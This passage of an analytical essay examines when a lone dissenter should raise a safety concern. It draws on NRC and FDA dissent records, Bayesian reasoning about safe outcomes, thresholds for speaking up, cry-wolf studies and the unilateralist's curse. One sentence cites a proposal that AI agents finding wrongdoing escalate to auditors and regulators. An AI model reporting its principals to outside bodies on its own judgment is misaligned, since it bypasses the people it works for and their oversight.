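An older and more detailed review, the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), covers all 47 objections that the agency had received and processed since 1994. A panel read them to find people who deserved recognition for contributing to the agency's work or to public safety. It started with 16 candidates and dropped three whose objections were not significant enough. Six of the remaining 13 had already received recognition, and the panel recommended it for the other seven. The panel therefore considered 13 of the 47 objections, or 28%, worth rewarding.

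Changed decisions are harder to count. The panel proposed cash-style awards for two of the seven because their objections had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions" (NRC, 2002). So at least two of the 47 changed a decision, and the real number may well be higher, because the review does not describe what the six earlier award-winners had achieved.

The NRC (2006) reported that it had closed two of the nine objections it accepted between May 2004 and the end of 2005. Both led to better procedures. One improved the way the agency assesses mock attacks on nuclear plants. In the other, the filer doubted that staff had properly reviewed the Oconee plant's restraints, which stop a broken pipe from whipping about. The panel decided that the review had been appropriate, but it also recommended changing the agency's method of rating safety problems and looking at the restraints again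 during a future inspection.

In 2017 an NRC panel considered two objections from Troy Pruett, a senior manager at the agency. An emergency diesel generator had exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The plant's licence allowed it to run for 10 days with one of its two generators out of action, and the NRC had extended that limit to 21 days and then to 62. Pruett argued that the extensions broke with the agency's regulations and practices.

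Most of the panel thought the NRC had been right to approve the extensions. But Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, counts at least nine of the 18 observations in the panel's report as confirming what Pruett had claimed. The plant's owner had calculated the risk assuming that no other safety equipment would be out of service. For the first extension, the agency's staff had not independently checked the owner's risk figures. Two years earlier, the staff had refused a very similar request from another plant, citing the same guidance. Lochbaum was a long-standing critic of the agency and was plainly exasperated, so a defender of the agency might describe the report differently. A tally of wins and losses would record Pruett as having lost, but most readers of the 18 observations would not conclude that he was simply wrong. The observations concern whether the staff followed its own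 rules and justified its choices, and they do not establish how dangerous it was to run the reactor.

It is not always clear what to count as one warning, or whether a filing is a warning at all. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) addresses the filer's points one by one and rejects, for example, a complaint that an inspection report had not made clear who identified a problem. The NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005* concerns recordkeeping in one of the agency's regions. Counting these with objections about reactor safety would make the rate of correct warnings mean very little.

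The formal cases are also an unusual sample of the agency's disagreements. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC report, observes that the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year and that nobody can measure how often staff settle a difference of view in ordinary work. When colleagues accept an objection informally, there is nothing to file, so the objections that reach a panel are the ones that earlier conversations failed to resolve. The formal record therefore probably understates how often a lone objector has a point.

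### Drug reviewers and their managers

The US Food and Drug Administration must publish its reviewers' assessments of a new drug after approving it, and these also sometimes record disagreements. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers the documents for all 174 new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. For 42 of them, about a quarter, reviewers or managers had recorded at least one disagreement. Some were about which patients should get the drug or what safety warnings it should carry. In 12 cases, reviewers or managers disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all.

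The doubters lost all 12 of these arguments because the study could include only drugs that the agency approved. When reviewers persuade the agency to turn a drug down, there is no approval package to publish. In 11 of the 12 cases the agency attached a condition to its approval, such as further study after the drug went on sale or a programme for managing its risks, and some of those conditions may have answered the doubters' concerns.

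Only 18 of the 155 separate disagreements were between reviewers in the same discipline. The rest were between disciplines or involved managers. When medical reviewers took part in a dispute over approval, they opposed it in five cases out of six, whereas division directors opposed it in one out of nine. That may mean that the people closest to the data see more to worry about. It could equally mean that directors weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, while reviewers have the job of looking for those risks.

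MacGregor and colleagues did not check whether the disputed drugs later harmed patients, so their figures show how often experts disagree but not how often the doubters were right. The same limit applies to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers votes by the FDA's outside advisers from 2010 to 2021. The agency went against 25 of their 207 votes on first approvals, and in 20 of those cases it approved a drug that the advisers had voted against.

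### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Opponents of precautionary regulation often say that it produces many false alarms, so Hansen and Tickner collected every alleged example they could find, 88 in all, and checked each against the scientific literature. The European Environment Agency published the results in 2013.

A case counted as a genuine false alarm if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more), that the risk was not there. Only four of the 88 cases met this standard: the US programme of vaccination against swine flu in 1976, a US warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. For another third, the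 evidence was still too uncertain to tell.

The finding of 4 false alarms in 88 cases does not mean that about 5% of warnings are false alarms. The 88 were cases that people had already called false alarms, mostly in a few books by critics of regulation, and nobody knows how many regulations they came from. The definition also leaves out any scare that regulators ignored. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism began with a study of 12 children, and large studies found no such link. British vaccination rates fell for a time. This was clearly a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but Hansen and Tickner classify it as an "unregulated alarm" because no health agency acted on it.

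The review's conclusion that false alarms are few compared with missed warnings is therefore stronger than its evidence allows. The European Environment Agency's studies of missed warnings were also a hand-picked set. The review does show that critics chose their examples carelessly, since most of their supposed false alarms were real hazards, undecided cases, or warnings that were never acted on.

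The records use the idea of being right in quite different ways:

| Record | Result | What it means for a dissenter to be "right" |
|---|---|---|
| NRC objections, 1994–2002 | 13 of 47 worth recognizing; at least 2 changed a decision | Reviewers found the objection valuable |
| NRC objections, 2004–2014 | 24 decided; no published count of changes | The agency changed its position |
| New drugs, MacGregor and colleagues | 12 of 174 approvals disputed | Not measured; the drug would have to prove unsafe or ineffective |
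| Alleged false alarms, Hansen and Tickner | 4 of 88 genuine | The suspected hazard exists, whether or not most experts believed in it |

Averaging these figures would make no sense, because one is a share of objections, another a share of drugs and another a share of accusations. The last is not about minorities, since most of the experts on the government's advisory committee supported the swine flu programme. This material provides no base rate, so a dissenter has to rely on more specific evidence, such as whether there are anomalous data and whether other specialists take them seriously.

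An organization could estimate how often its own safety warnings prove right. It would log every objection with a probability attached, including those colleagues settled informally, and check a few years later whether the danger had been real. Waiting to see whether an accident happens would not be enough.

### What a safe outcome proves

Suppose a dissenter thinks a spacecraft has a 1-in-20 chance of failing on each flight, and the majority thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000. An outsider who can't tell who is right gives each view a 50% probability. The spacecraft then flies once and returns safely.

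If the dissenter is right, the chance of a safe flight was 0.95. If the majority is right, it was 0.999. The outsider multiplies each view's starting probability by the chance it gave to what happened, and then divides by the total:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.487

One safe flight lowers the probability that the dissenter is right from 50% to about 49%. Each further safe flight multiplies the odds that the dissenter is right by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951.

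| Safe flights in a row | Probability that the dissenter is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 60 | 5% |

It takes 60 safe flights to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the dissenter being right. Colleagues will usually have stopped listening long before then, but even if the dissenter is right, the first 13 flights are more likely than not to all be safe.

A failure is much more informative, because it is 50 times as likely if the dissenter is right. If the first flight failed, an outsider who began with even odds would move to 50 to 1 in the dissenter's favour. Even if 60 safe flights had lowered the outsider's probability that the dissenter was right to 5%, a single failure would raise it to about 71%.

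Smaller risks take longer to test. If the dissenter had said 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 20, it would take more than 330 safe flights to reach 20 to 1 against that estimate. The space shuttle flew only 135 times, and NASA kept changing it throughout.

Changes in conditions matter because the calculation assumes that every flight carries the same risk. All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster survived launch, which on these figures would cut the probability that a warning of a 1-in-20 risk per flight was right to about 23%. But none of those flights had tested the cold that Thiokol's engineers feared, so their safety record was almost no evidence against the engineers' warning.

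People can learn far more by inspecting the hardware afterwards than from the safe landing alone. Suppose both sides agree before the flight that the chance of finding deep damage on a vehicle that returns safely is 80% if the dissenter is right and 10% if the majority is right. If engineers then find no deep damage, the odds on the dissenter's view are multiplied by 0.2/0.9, and with the small effect of the safe landing its probability drops to about 17%. Finding no damage lowers the odds about as much as 30 safe flights would. If they do find deep damage, the probability of the dissenter's view rises to about 88%, even though the crew came home.

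These figures are also invented, but they show how engineers can misread a near miss. When a booster comes back with scorched seals, people may be reassured that it survived, but the scorching is much stronger evidence of danger than its survival is of safety.

Unless both sides commit to predictions beforehand, hindsight bias will lead each to conclude that the damage was about what it had expected all along.

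### Judging the dissenter

Because outcomes are weak evidence of how well a dissenter judged, a fair assessment has to rest on the dissenter's estimate, reasoning and action at the time.

An estimate is the hardest of the three to check because a single outcome reveals little about its accuracy, but a career's worth of estimates can be checked. An engineer who gives 40 separate warnings of a 1-in-20 danger, and is right about the odds each time, should expect about two of them to end in harm. The other 38 will look like false alarms to anyone who isn't keeping count. Even if none of the 40 ended in harm, that would be only weak evidence against the engineer, because it would happen about 13% of the time with perfect estimates. If ten ended in harm, that would suggest the engineer had greatly underestimated the danger.

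The dissenter's reasoning is easier to judge, provided somebody wrote it down. A reviewer can check whether the dissenter had looked at the available data, could explain how the harm would happen, and changed the estimate when good evidence arrived. The reviewer can reduce outcome bias by imagining the opposite result and asking whether the same memo would still seem sensible. It would be better still for an outside reviewer to read the memo without knowing what happened.

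The action also has to be in proportion to the evidence, as a request for Turner's three-hour calculation would have been.

The majority's judgment deserves the same treatment, and the swine flu programme is a good example. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, and scientists believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. In March most of the government's advisory committee on vaccines wanted to vaccinate the whole country as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a clearer sign of a pandemic appeared, because he thought one should always be careful about putting foreign material into 200 million people.

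The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine, and the programme itself caused some deaths. But the other members had a real reason to fear that stored vaccine would reach people too late, so the outcome alone doesn't show that they panicked or that the lone member was wise. In 1957 flu had arrived early, and massive outbreaks began when doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses. Some experts say that the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few members discussed storage during a break and rejected it for that reason. According to the minutes, the full committee never really discussed it. Failing to do so in March 1976 was a mistake, whether or not an epidemic followed.

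## How likely harm must be before acting

The engineer who first put the risk at 20% may have lowered that estimate to about 3% after hearing nine colleagues put it at 1%. The engineer now agrees with them that the system will probably be fine, and may feel there is nothing left to say.

People often act on dangers they think unlikely. Someone who smells gas at bedtime gets up to check the stove, although it is nearly always nothing, because checking takes a minute and an explosion could kill the family. For an engineer, how likely the harm must be to justify a particular action depends on the action's drawbacks and how much harm it could prevent.

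### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that deciding how much evidence is enough requires considering how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence to be strong enough. A manufacturer testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than one testing a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

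Whether a committee should call a system safe depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. A 97% chance that nothing will go wrong is good enough for a batch of belt buckles but far too low for an airliner. So two engineers can agree that the risk is 3% and still disagree about whether the system is safe. If the committee never discusses how bad a mistake would be, it still applies some threshold, but nobody has chosen it deliberately.

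Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to experiments on whether dioxins cause cancer. Researchers give the chemical to some laboratory animals and compare them with untreated ones. Some animals in both groups will get cancer, so the researchers have to decide how large a difference counts as an effect of the chemical. Requiring a larger difference makes them less likely to condemn a harmless chemical but more likely to miss a real danger. They can reduce both errors only by running a better experiment, for example with more animals. Otherwise they have to balance one error against the other, and Douglas argues that the balance should depend on the harm each would do.

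A colleague who tells a dissenter that the evidence "isn't statistically significant" has also chosen a threshold for acting, probably without meaning to. At the conventional 5% level, a harmless chemical looks harmful in about one experiment out of twenty. The convention limits false alarms regardless of how serious a missed danger would be, and nobody designed it for deciding whether to spend three hours on a calculation.

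Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it very likely that the whole lot is free of active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who declares the lot safe or unsafe will be wrong for one of them, so Jeffrey thought the scientist should give both the same probability and let each decide.

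Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that announcing a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 3%, so the scientist still has to judge the strength of the evidence. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the problem one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. His reply does little to help an engineer who has to write some number in the memo.

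Douglas's more practical answer to Jeffrey is that before scientists report a probability, they have already decided which method to trust, which data are sound and how to read them, and an error in any of these decisions can hurt somebody. For example, the team assessing the debris strike on Columbia had to decide whether to believe a program that predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. A manager who receives only the final estimate cannot see such choices. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but still concludes that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgments.

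Jeffrey's division of labour is mostly right for a dissenter. The risk owner should decide how much risk is tolerable, and "about 3%, mainly because I don't trust the thermal model" is more useful to that person than "unsafe". But the dissenter has to decide whether to speak up, because the risk owner doesn't yet know about the concern, and that decision needs a threshold.

### A rule for speaking up

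Under the usual rule, a precaution is worth taking when its cost, C, is less than p × L, where L is the possible loss and p is the probability of that loss without the precaution. This means that p must be greater than C/L. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) used this rule in an experiment. If a check costs $10,000 and a failure would cost $1 million, the check is worth doing when the chance of failure is above 1%.

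A lone engineer usually can't order the check and can only ask for it. Asking has a cost of its own, k, which the engineer and the others pay whatever happens. It includes the time spent preparing the case, the hour everyone spends in the meeting, and some irritation. There is then a chance r that the group stops to check. If it does, the check costs C and averts the loss L if the danger is real. On average, speaking up gains

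r × (p × L − C) − k

This is positive when

p > C/L + k/(rL)

The first term is the threshold for the check itself. The second accounts for the burden of asking and the chance that nobody listens.

Suppose that, in thousands of dollars, L is 1,000, C is 10 and k is 1, and that the group has a one-in-four chance of agreeing to check. The threshold is then 10/1,000 + 1/(0.25 × 1,000), or 1.4%. Denouncing the project in public might raise the chance of a check to one in two, but it would also raise k to 100 because of lost contracts, damaged reputations and perhaps the loss of the engineer's job. The threshold would then be 10/1,000 + 100/(0.5 × 1,000), or 21%.

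The table compares both thresholds with the estimates from the running example. In that example, the right way to pool estimates depends on how independently the nine colleagues reached their view.

| Estimate of the risk | Ask for a check (threshold 1.4%) | Denounce the project (threshold 21%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each colleague's own estimate, 1% | No | No |
| Ten separate opinions, log-odds pooling, 1.4% | About even | No |
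| Ten separate opinions, plain average, 2.9% | Yes | No |
| Two opinions, log-odds pooling, 4.8% | Yes | No |
| Two opinions, plain average, 10.5% | Yes | No |
| The engineer's original estimate, 20% | Yes | No |

An engineer who has lowered their estimate of the probability of harm from 20% to 2.9% should still ask for the check, even though the worry is probably mistaken. The drastic act isn't justified even for an engineer who ignores the colleagues and stays at 20%. If the act were certain to bring about a check, the probability of harm would still have to reach 11% to justify it, which is higher than every pooled estimate.

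When p is above 21%, going public is better than doing nothing, but asking quietly may be better still. With these figures, going public gains more than asking quietly only when p is above about 41%. At 30%, for example, asking quietly gains 71.5 on average and going public gains 45. If the engineer has already asked and the group has refused, going public should instead be compared with doing nothing more. However, if the colleagues looked hard at the evidence before refusing, the engineer should probably lower p.

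The rule assumes that a check always finds the fault. If a check would find it only half the time, it averts half the expected loss, and the threshold for asking for one doubles to 2.8%. The engineer whose estimate is 2.9% would then only just have reason to speak.

People can sometimes use the rule to avoid an argument altogether. In the invented figures for Turner's committee, she put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 20,000 and two of her colleagues put it at 1 in 500,000. If three hours of an engineer's time cost $500, the calculation is worth doing on her estimate when the disaster would cost more than $10 million. On her colleagues' estimate, the threshold is $250 million. A reactor accident without working containment cooling could easily cost more than that, so both sides had reason to do the calculation even though their estimates differed by a factor of 25.

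### What a false alarm costs later

The only harms of a false alarm considered so far are some awkwardness and a wasted check. It may do more harm later if colleagues remember it and ignore the next warning. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and much of the evidence comes from weather forecasting. In the years before 2015, about three-quarters of US tornado warnings were false alarms, according to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*.

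Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. In areas where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings, so forecasters could not expect to save lives simply by warning more readily. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they have since raised their threshold for issuing warnings and miss more storms as a result.

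These effects are large, and people also lose time to warnings. Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, which *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values at $2.7 billion a year. But Simmons and Sutter had records of deaths, not of who took shelter, so they could not show directly that people had stopped listening to warnings.

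LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested the effect in a controlled experiment. Students played managers of a road maintenance company over 60 nights. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting made sense when the chance of freezing was 20% or more. A computer recommended salting at a 10% chance of freezing for some students, and only at 20%, 30% or 40% for others. At the 10% threshold, 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, compared with 53% at the 40% threshold.

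LeClerc analysed the choices of 354 students. Those with the most cautious adviser made the worst decisions. When they saw only the advice, their expected cost was $1,084 a night, compared with about $963 if they had obeyed it every night and $920 under the best possible strategy. So they lost more by ignoring the adviser than they would have lost through its excessive caution. But the groups did not differ much. Raising the adviser's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference, and LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) report in the published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, that very low false alarm rates also led to worse decisions.

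Telling the students the probability of freezing helped more. With the adviser set at the correct 20%, showing the probability beside the advice lowered the expected cost from $1,050 to $991, and students followed the advice more often.

In a game of 100 rounds run by Bolton and Katok, players could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. Paying made sense only when the loss was more than 75% likely, so advice to pay was the exception, like a warning. Players who saw the probability paid in 88% of the rounds in which they should have, while those who saw only the computer's recommendation paid in 62%. The more often earlier forecasts had turned out wrong, the less players heeded a new warning, especially if they saw only the recommendation. Explaining how the computer arrived at its recommendations did little to make up for the missing probabilities.

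The evidence from real storms is less consistent. Trainor and colleagues surveyed households soon after severe weather and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Yet more than half the warnings in most areas were false, and nearly 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. False alarms that people hadn't noticed seem unlikely to have made them lose faith in warnings, so something else about those counties may explain the result. The researchers urged caution about it and listed earlier studies of hurricanes and floods that had found no cry-wolf effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people in the southeastern United States took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common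 were, if anything, more likely to shelter.

None of these studies looked at engineers warning their colleagues. A small team resembles the laboratory more than a county does, because the same people hear one person's warnings repeatedly and remember how they turned out. But colleagues can ask the engineer for reasons, which the students could not do with the computer. A dissenter probably loses some credibility after a false alarm, though less than nervous dissenters expect.

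The rule can include that loss. Suppose a false alarm today would cut the engineer's chance of being heeded next time from 25% to 20%, and the engineer will put the probability of harm at 10% next time. Speaking up then would gain 17 instead of 21.5. Adding this loss of 4.5 to today's k raises k from 1 to 5.5 and the threshold from 1.4% to 3.2%. An engineer who puts today's probability of harm at 2.9% should now let the matter go, and one who puts it at 4.8% should still speak up.

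The experiments suggest that engineers lose less credibility over a false alarm if they state the probability of failure. An engineer who says, "I think there's about a 3% chance of this, and the check costs $10,000," has already predicted that the check will probably find nothing, so a clean result is less embarrassing than if they had announced that the system would fail.

### Humility and silence

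There is a strong case for keeping quiet, because the rule often depends on telling a 1% chance of harm from a 3% chance, and hardly anyone can do that reliably. An engineer with a good imagination can describe how almost any component might fail and feel that 2% is a modest estimate for each. But if the engineer has 50 such worries about one project, and they are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is about 64%. If similar projects rarely fail, most of those estimates must be far too high, and the engineer doesn't know which.

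Checks also take time that people might have used to find a more serious problem. In any large group, someone's estimate of the risk will be the highest, so the person who feels obliged to speak may be the one who has made the biggest mistake. This problem gets worse when many people can act separately.

One argument for speaking up is that a disaster costs far more than a check. If a check costs 10 and a disaster costs 1,000, a hundred checks cost as much as one disaster. An engineer whose requests for a check turn out to be false alarms 95 times in 100 therefore still saves a great deal of money, and possibly lives. The engineer's 2.9% estimate also already gives the nine colleagues' opinions their full weight. An engineer who sees that this estimate is above the threshold but stays silent because the others disagree is counting those opinions twice.

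Silence also misleads people. The officials who approved Challenger's launch believed Thiokol had no objection. If everyone with a doubt defers to an apparent consensus, nobody can tell how many people actually agree.

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, estimated how much accepting false alarms might have saved at several volcanoes. In 2014 Mount Ontake in Japan erupted with little warning and killed 63 people. The researchers calculated that acting on a computer forecast could have cut the losses there by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the estimated saving was 36% over about a decade. For long periods the precautions cost more than doing nothing, and they produced a net saving only when an eruption came. The estimates are based on past eruptions, and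 the researchers say they support more cautious warnings only if the public keeps heeding them.

Humility is a good reason to lower an estimate of how likely harm is, and to avoid drastic acts, which burden other people and are justified only when harm is quite likely. It is a much weaker reason not to ask for a check that takes little effort. An engineer with 50 worries should ask about the two or three with the best evidence.

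### Where the rule breaks down

As L grows, both terms of the threshold shrink towards zero. If the harm is the end of the world, even a tiny probability seems to justify any sacrifice. Jeffrey noticed this pattern of reasoning in Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider could have used the rule in the same way to demand that CERN abandon the machine because of a probability nobody could estimate. But others could claim that the abandoned research would have prevented a different catastrophe, and the rule gives no way to choose between two enormous losses with made-up probabilities.

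A partial remedy is to ask for evidence of a danger before multiplying its probability by its severity. Thiokol's engineers had the black grease from the coldest flight, while the collider's critics had nothing comparable. Actions that take little effort also remain reasonable when the probability is unclear. CERN's safety reports, for example, were well worth the physicists' time.

Some theorists prefer not to use probabilities. Under the minimax criterion, which Jeffrey took from the statistician Abraham Wald, you choose the action whose worst result is least bad. An engineer following it would always want the check, because wasting 10 is better than losing 1,000, however unlikely the loss is. Jeffrey thought this was extreme pessimism, since it means treating Nature as an opponent who wants to hurt us. He accepted that such caution might sometimes be wise, but said that nobody had explained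 when.

Even with ordinary losses, the dissenter has to guess most of the numbers. Jeffrey reported that many statisticians of his time thought numerical probabilities often couldn't be justified. But the rule needs only rough ratios, such as whether a failure would cost 100 times as much as the check or 10 times. Working out the threshold first helps, because the dissenter then only has to judge whether the risk is clearly above or below it. An engineer who can only place the risk between 0.1% and 10% can't use a threshold of 1.4% to decide, but can see that a better estimate is needed first. Writing the costs down before calculating also helps, because it is easy to keep adjusting L until you get the answer you wanted.

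When lives are at stake, L depends on a value judgment that reasonable people disagree about and technical evidence can't settle. Ardid and colleagues quote official values of $2.7 million for a life in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. Suppose a $1 million precaution would prevent an accident that would kill ten people. The threshold for acting is 3.7% with the New Zealand figure and 0.8% with the American one, so an engineer who puts the probability of the accident at 2.9% should recommend the precaution in the United States but not in New Zealand.

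The rule also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. If the company pays for the check and the families next door would suffer the failure, the rule treats a saving to the company as a fair exchange for a small risk to the families. Most people would think the families were entitled to a say. An astronaut can ask about the heat shield and refuse to fly, but an infant on a respirator can't ask or refuse. Douglas's distinction between wronging research subjects and misleading people with the results may help here. Researchers must not experiment on people without their consent because doing so wrongs those people, whether or not the results mislead anybody, and no gain in knowledge makes up for that.

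Douglas does not claim that imposing a risk on people is similar, but if it is, the engineer has a reason to make sure that those people, or someone acting for them, know about the risk even when p is below 1.4%. This is a stronger reason to tell people than to stop the project, because stopping it can also harm people whom nobody has asked. For example, the survivors waiting for supplies across the earthquake-damaged bridge had not agreed to a four-hour delay for food and medicine.

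## Choosing between raising a concern, withholding a signature and acting alone

The engineer whose estimate has settled at 2.9% has good reason to ask for a check and no good reason to denounce the project in public. There are several options between those two, and they differ in how much control they leave to everyone else. It helps to order them by whether colleagues can check the reasoning and whether they can undo the step if it was a mistake.

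| Action | Who still decides | What others can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | The group | Answer it |
| Put the estimate in writing | The group | Check the reasoning, now or years later |
| Request a test | The group | Read the result; only the time is lost |
| Vote no or decline to sign | The group, unless it needs every signature | Outvote the dissenter, or accept the risk openly |
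| Appeal upward | Someone more senior | Put the other side of the case |
| Resign | The group, without the dissenter | Replace the person, though not everything they knew |
| Go to a regulator | An outside body with legal authority | Reply to the inquiry, though they can't call it off |
| Go public | Nobody in particular | Publish a rebuttal, which fewer people may read |
| Release confidential material, or block the work, alone | The dissenter | Often nothing |

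The order of these options does not depend on how much each one harms the dissenter. Resigning, as several AI researchers have done, can end a career and barely affect the project. The dissenter also loses their vote and access to the evidence, so resigning makes little sense before an appeal. They can still argue their case after leaving, though. In NSPE's consumer product case, an engineer who had wanted extra safety tests left the company and a year later considered testifying at a public hearing on standards for such products, where the manufacturers could respond.

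Fear of the consequences can keep people to the options in the top rows. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that at least 14 of 30 whistleblowers had worried about the social consequences, 13 had worried about retaliation, and 12 had doubted that anyone would act. All 30 spoke out anyway, so the figures don't show how many others kept quiet.

Professional advice follows much the same order. The ethics committee of the IEEE, a society of electrical engineers, tells dissenters to build a clear technical case, keep the argument at the lowest managerial level possible, and make sure the issue is important enough before "going out on a limb". An annotated version of that advice, *Ethical Dissent*, adds that sometimes it is better to let the current product go and catch the problem on the next one. That is sensible for a minor defect but not for a faulty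 relief valve on an infant respirator. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) similarly proposes that AI agents that find evidence of severe wrongdoing go first to internal compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, then to a regulator.

Most good warnings don't require anyone to act alone. Thiokol's engineers wanted to delay the Challenger launch, Columbia's debris team wanted photographs of the shuttle, and Okamura wanted TEPCO to take an old tsunami into account.

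### How ten careful people can make one bad decision

Suppose ten engineers know of a flaw that would let criminals take over the controls of chemical plants, and any of them could publish the details. Publishing would do more harm than good. Each engineer considers the question honestly and alone, with a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is justified. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that somebody publishes. With twenty engineers, that chance is about 64%.

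None of the ten engineers is reckless, and each is right 95% of the time. If they had voted, the chance of a mistaken majority would have been about 3 in a million. But any one of them can publish alone, so the decision is made by whoever rates the idea most highly.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) takes its name from the winner's curse in auctions, where the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. In the paper's model, each person's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, and people act if their estimate is above zero. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the act's true value is −1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the act worthwhile, and the chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 58%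 with five. The highest estimate tends to rise further above the true value as the group grows, even though the average estimate tends to get closer to it.

Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done this but didn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, though the results of his choice are harder to judge. In 1939 he realized that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He first vowed to tell no one, and other physicists may well have made the same choice. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started Britain's atomic bomb project.

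The 40% figure assumes that the ten engineers make their mistakes separately. If they all relied on one analysis, they would mostly be right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody publishes by mistake would fall towards 5%. But if that analysis were wrong, all ten would want to publish and none would object.

### Three ways to defer

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for cases where any member of a group could act alone for the common good. Each member should become less willing to do so, to the point where the group as a whole acts this way about as often as it should. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

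The simplest option is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be impossible if the people concerned cannot identify one another, or if sharing the information is itself dangerous. It may also fail to produce agreement, and someone with a minority safety judgment has usually already tried it without success.

People can also adjust their own estimates, as a sensible bidder does at an auction. Before deciding, each person asks what they would think if everyone else had studied the question and decided against acting. In the chemical plant example, suppose publishing is initially as likely to be right as wrong. Because the case for it is hard to see, an engineer who studies the evidence would favour publishing 30% of the time if it were right and 5% if it were wrong. An engineer who favours publishing can then put the odds that it is right at 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

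However, that engineer's choice matters only if the other nine have all decided against publishing, since otherwise the details are already public. Each decision against publishing multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.95, so nine of them lower the probability to 28%. If all nine relied on the same analysis, their decisions count as one, and the probability falls only to 82%. So the engineer first has to find out how independent the others were, as when pooling estimates. An engineer who has already lowered an estimate from 20% to 2.9% because of nine colleagues has made this correction and should not make it again.

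The adjustment works even when people can't talk to each other, if they can guess how many others are in the same position. In one version of the model, a sole decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, two people should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four people should each require an estimate above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make these calculations reliably in practice.

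Their remaining suggestion is that people keep their opinions but leave the decision to the group, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Group members might follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote or, if they cannot vote, imagine how a vote would turn out. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, although nobody would accept that rule. American microbiologists left a decision to the group in a similar way in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. The pause held until scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

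An engineer outnumbered nine to one already knows how a vote would go. Under the principle, the engineer should not publish but may still argue. That is good advice if the ten engineers are the right people to vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider widening the vote to everyone competent to judge, or to everyone the act would affect. They also note that a vote among those able to carry out a project may favour going ahead, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have learned how to do it. For a chemical plant, the wider vote might include the people living beside it, who may know nothing about the dispute.

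### Where the curse applies

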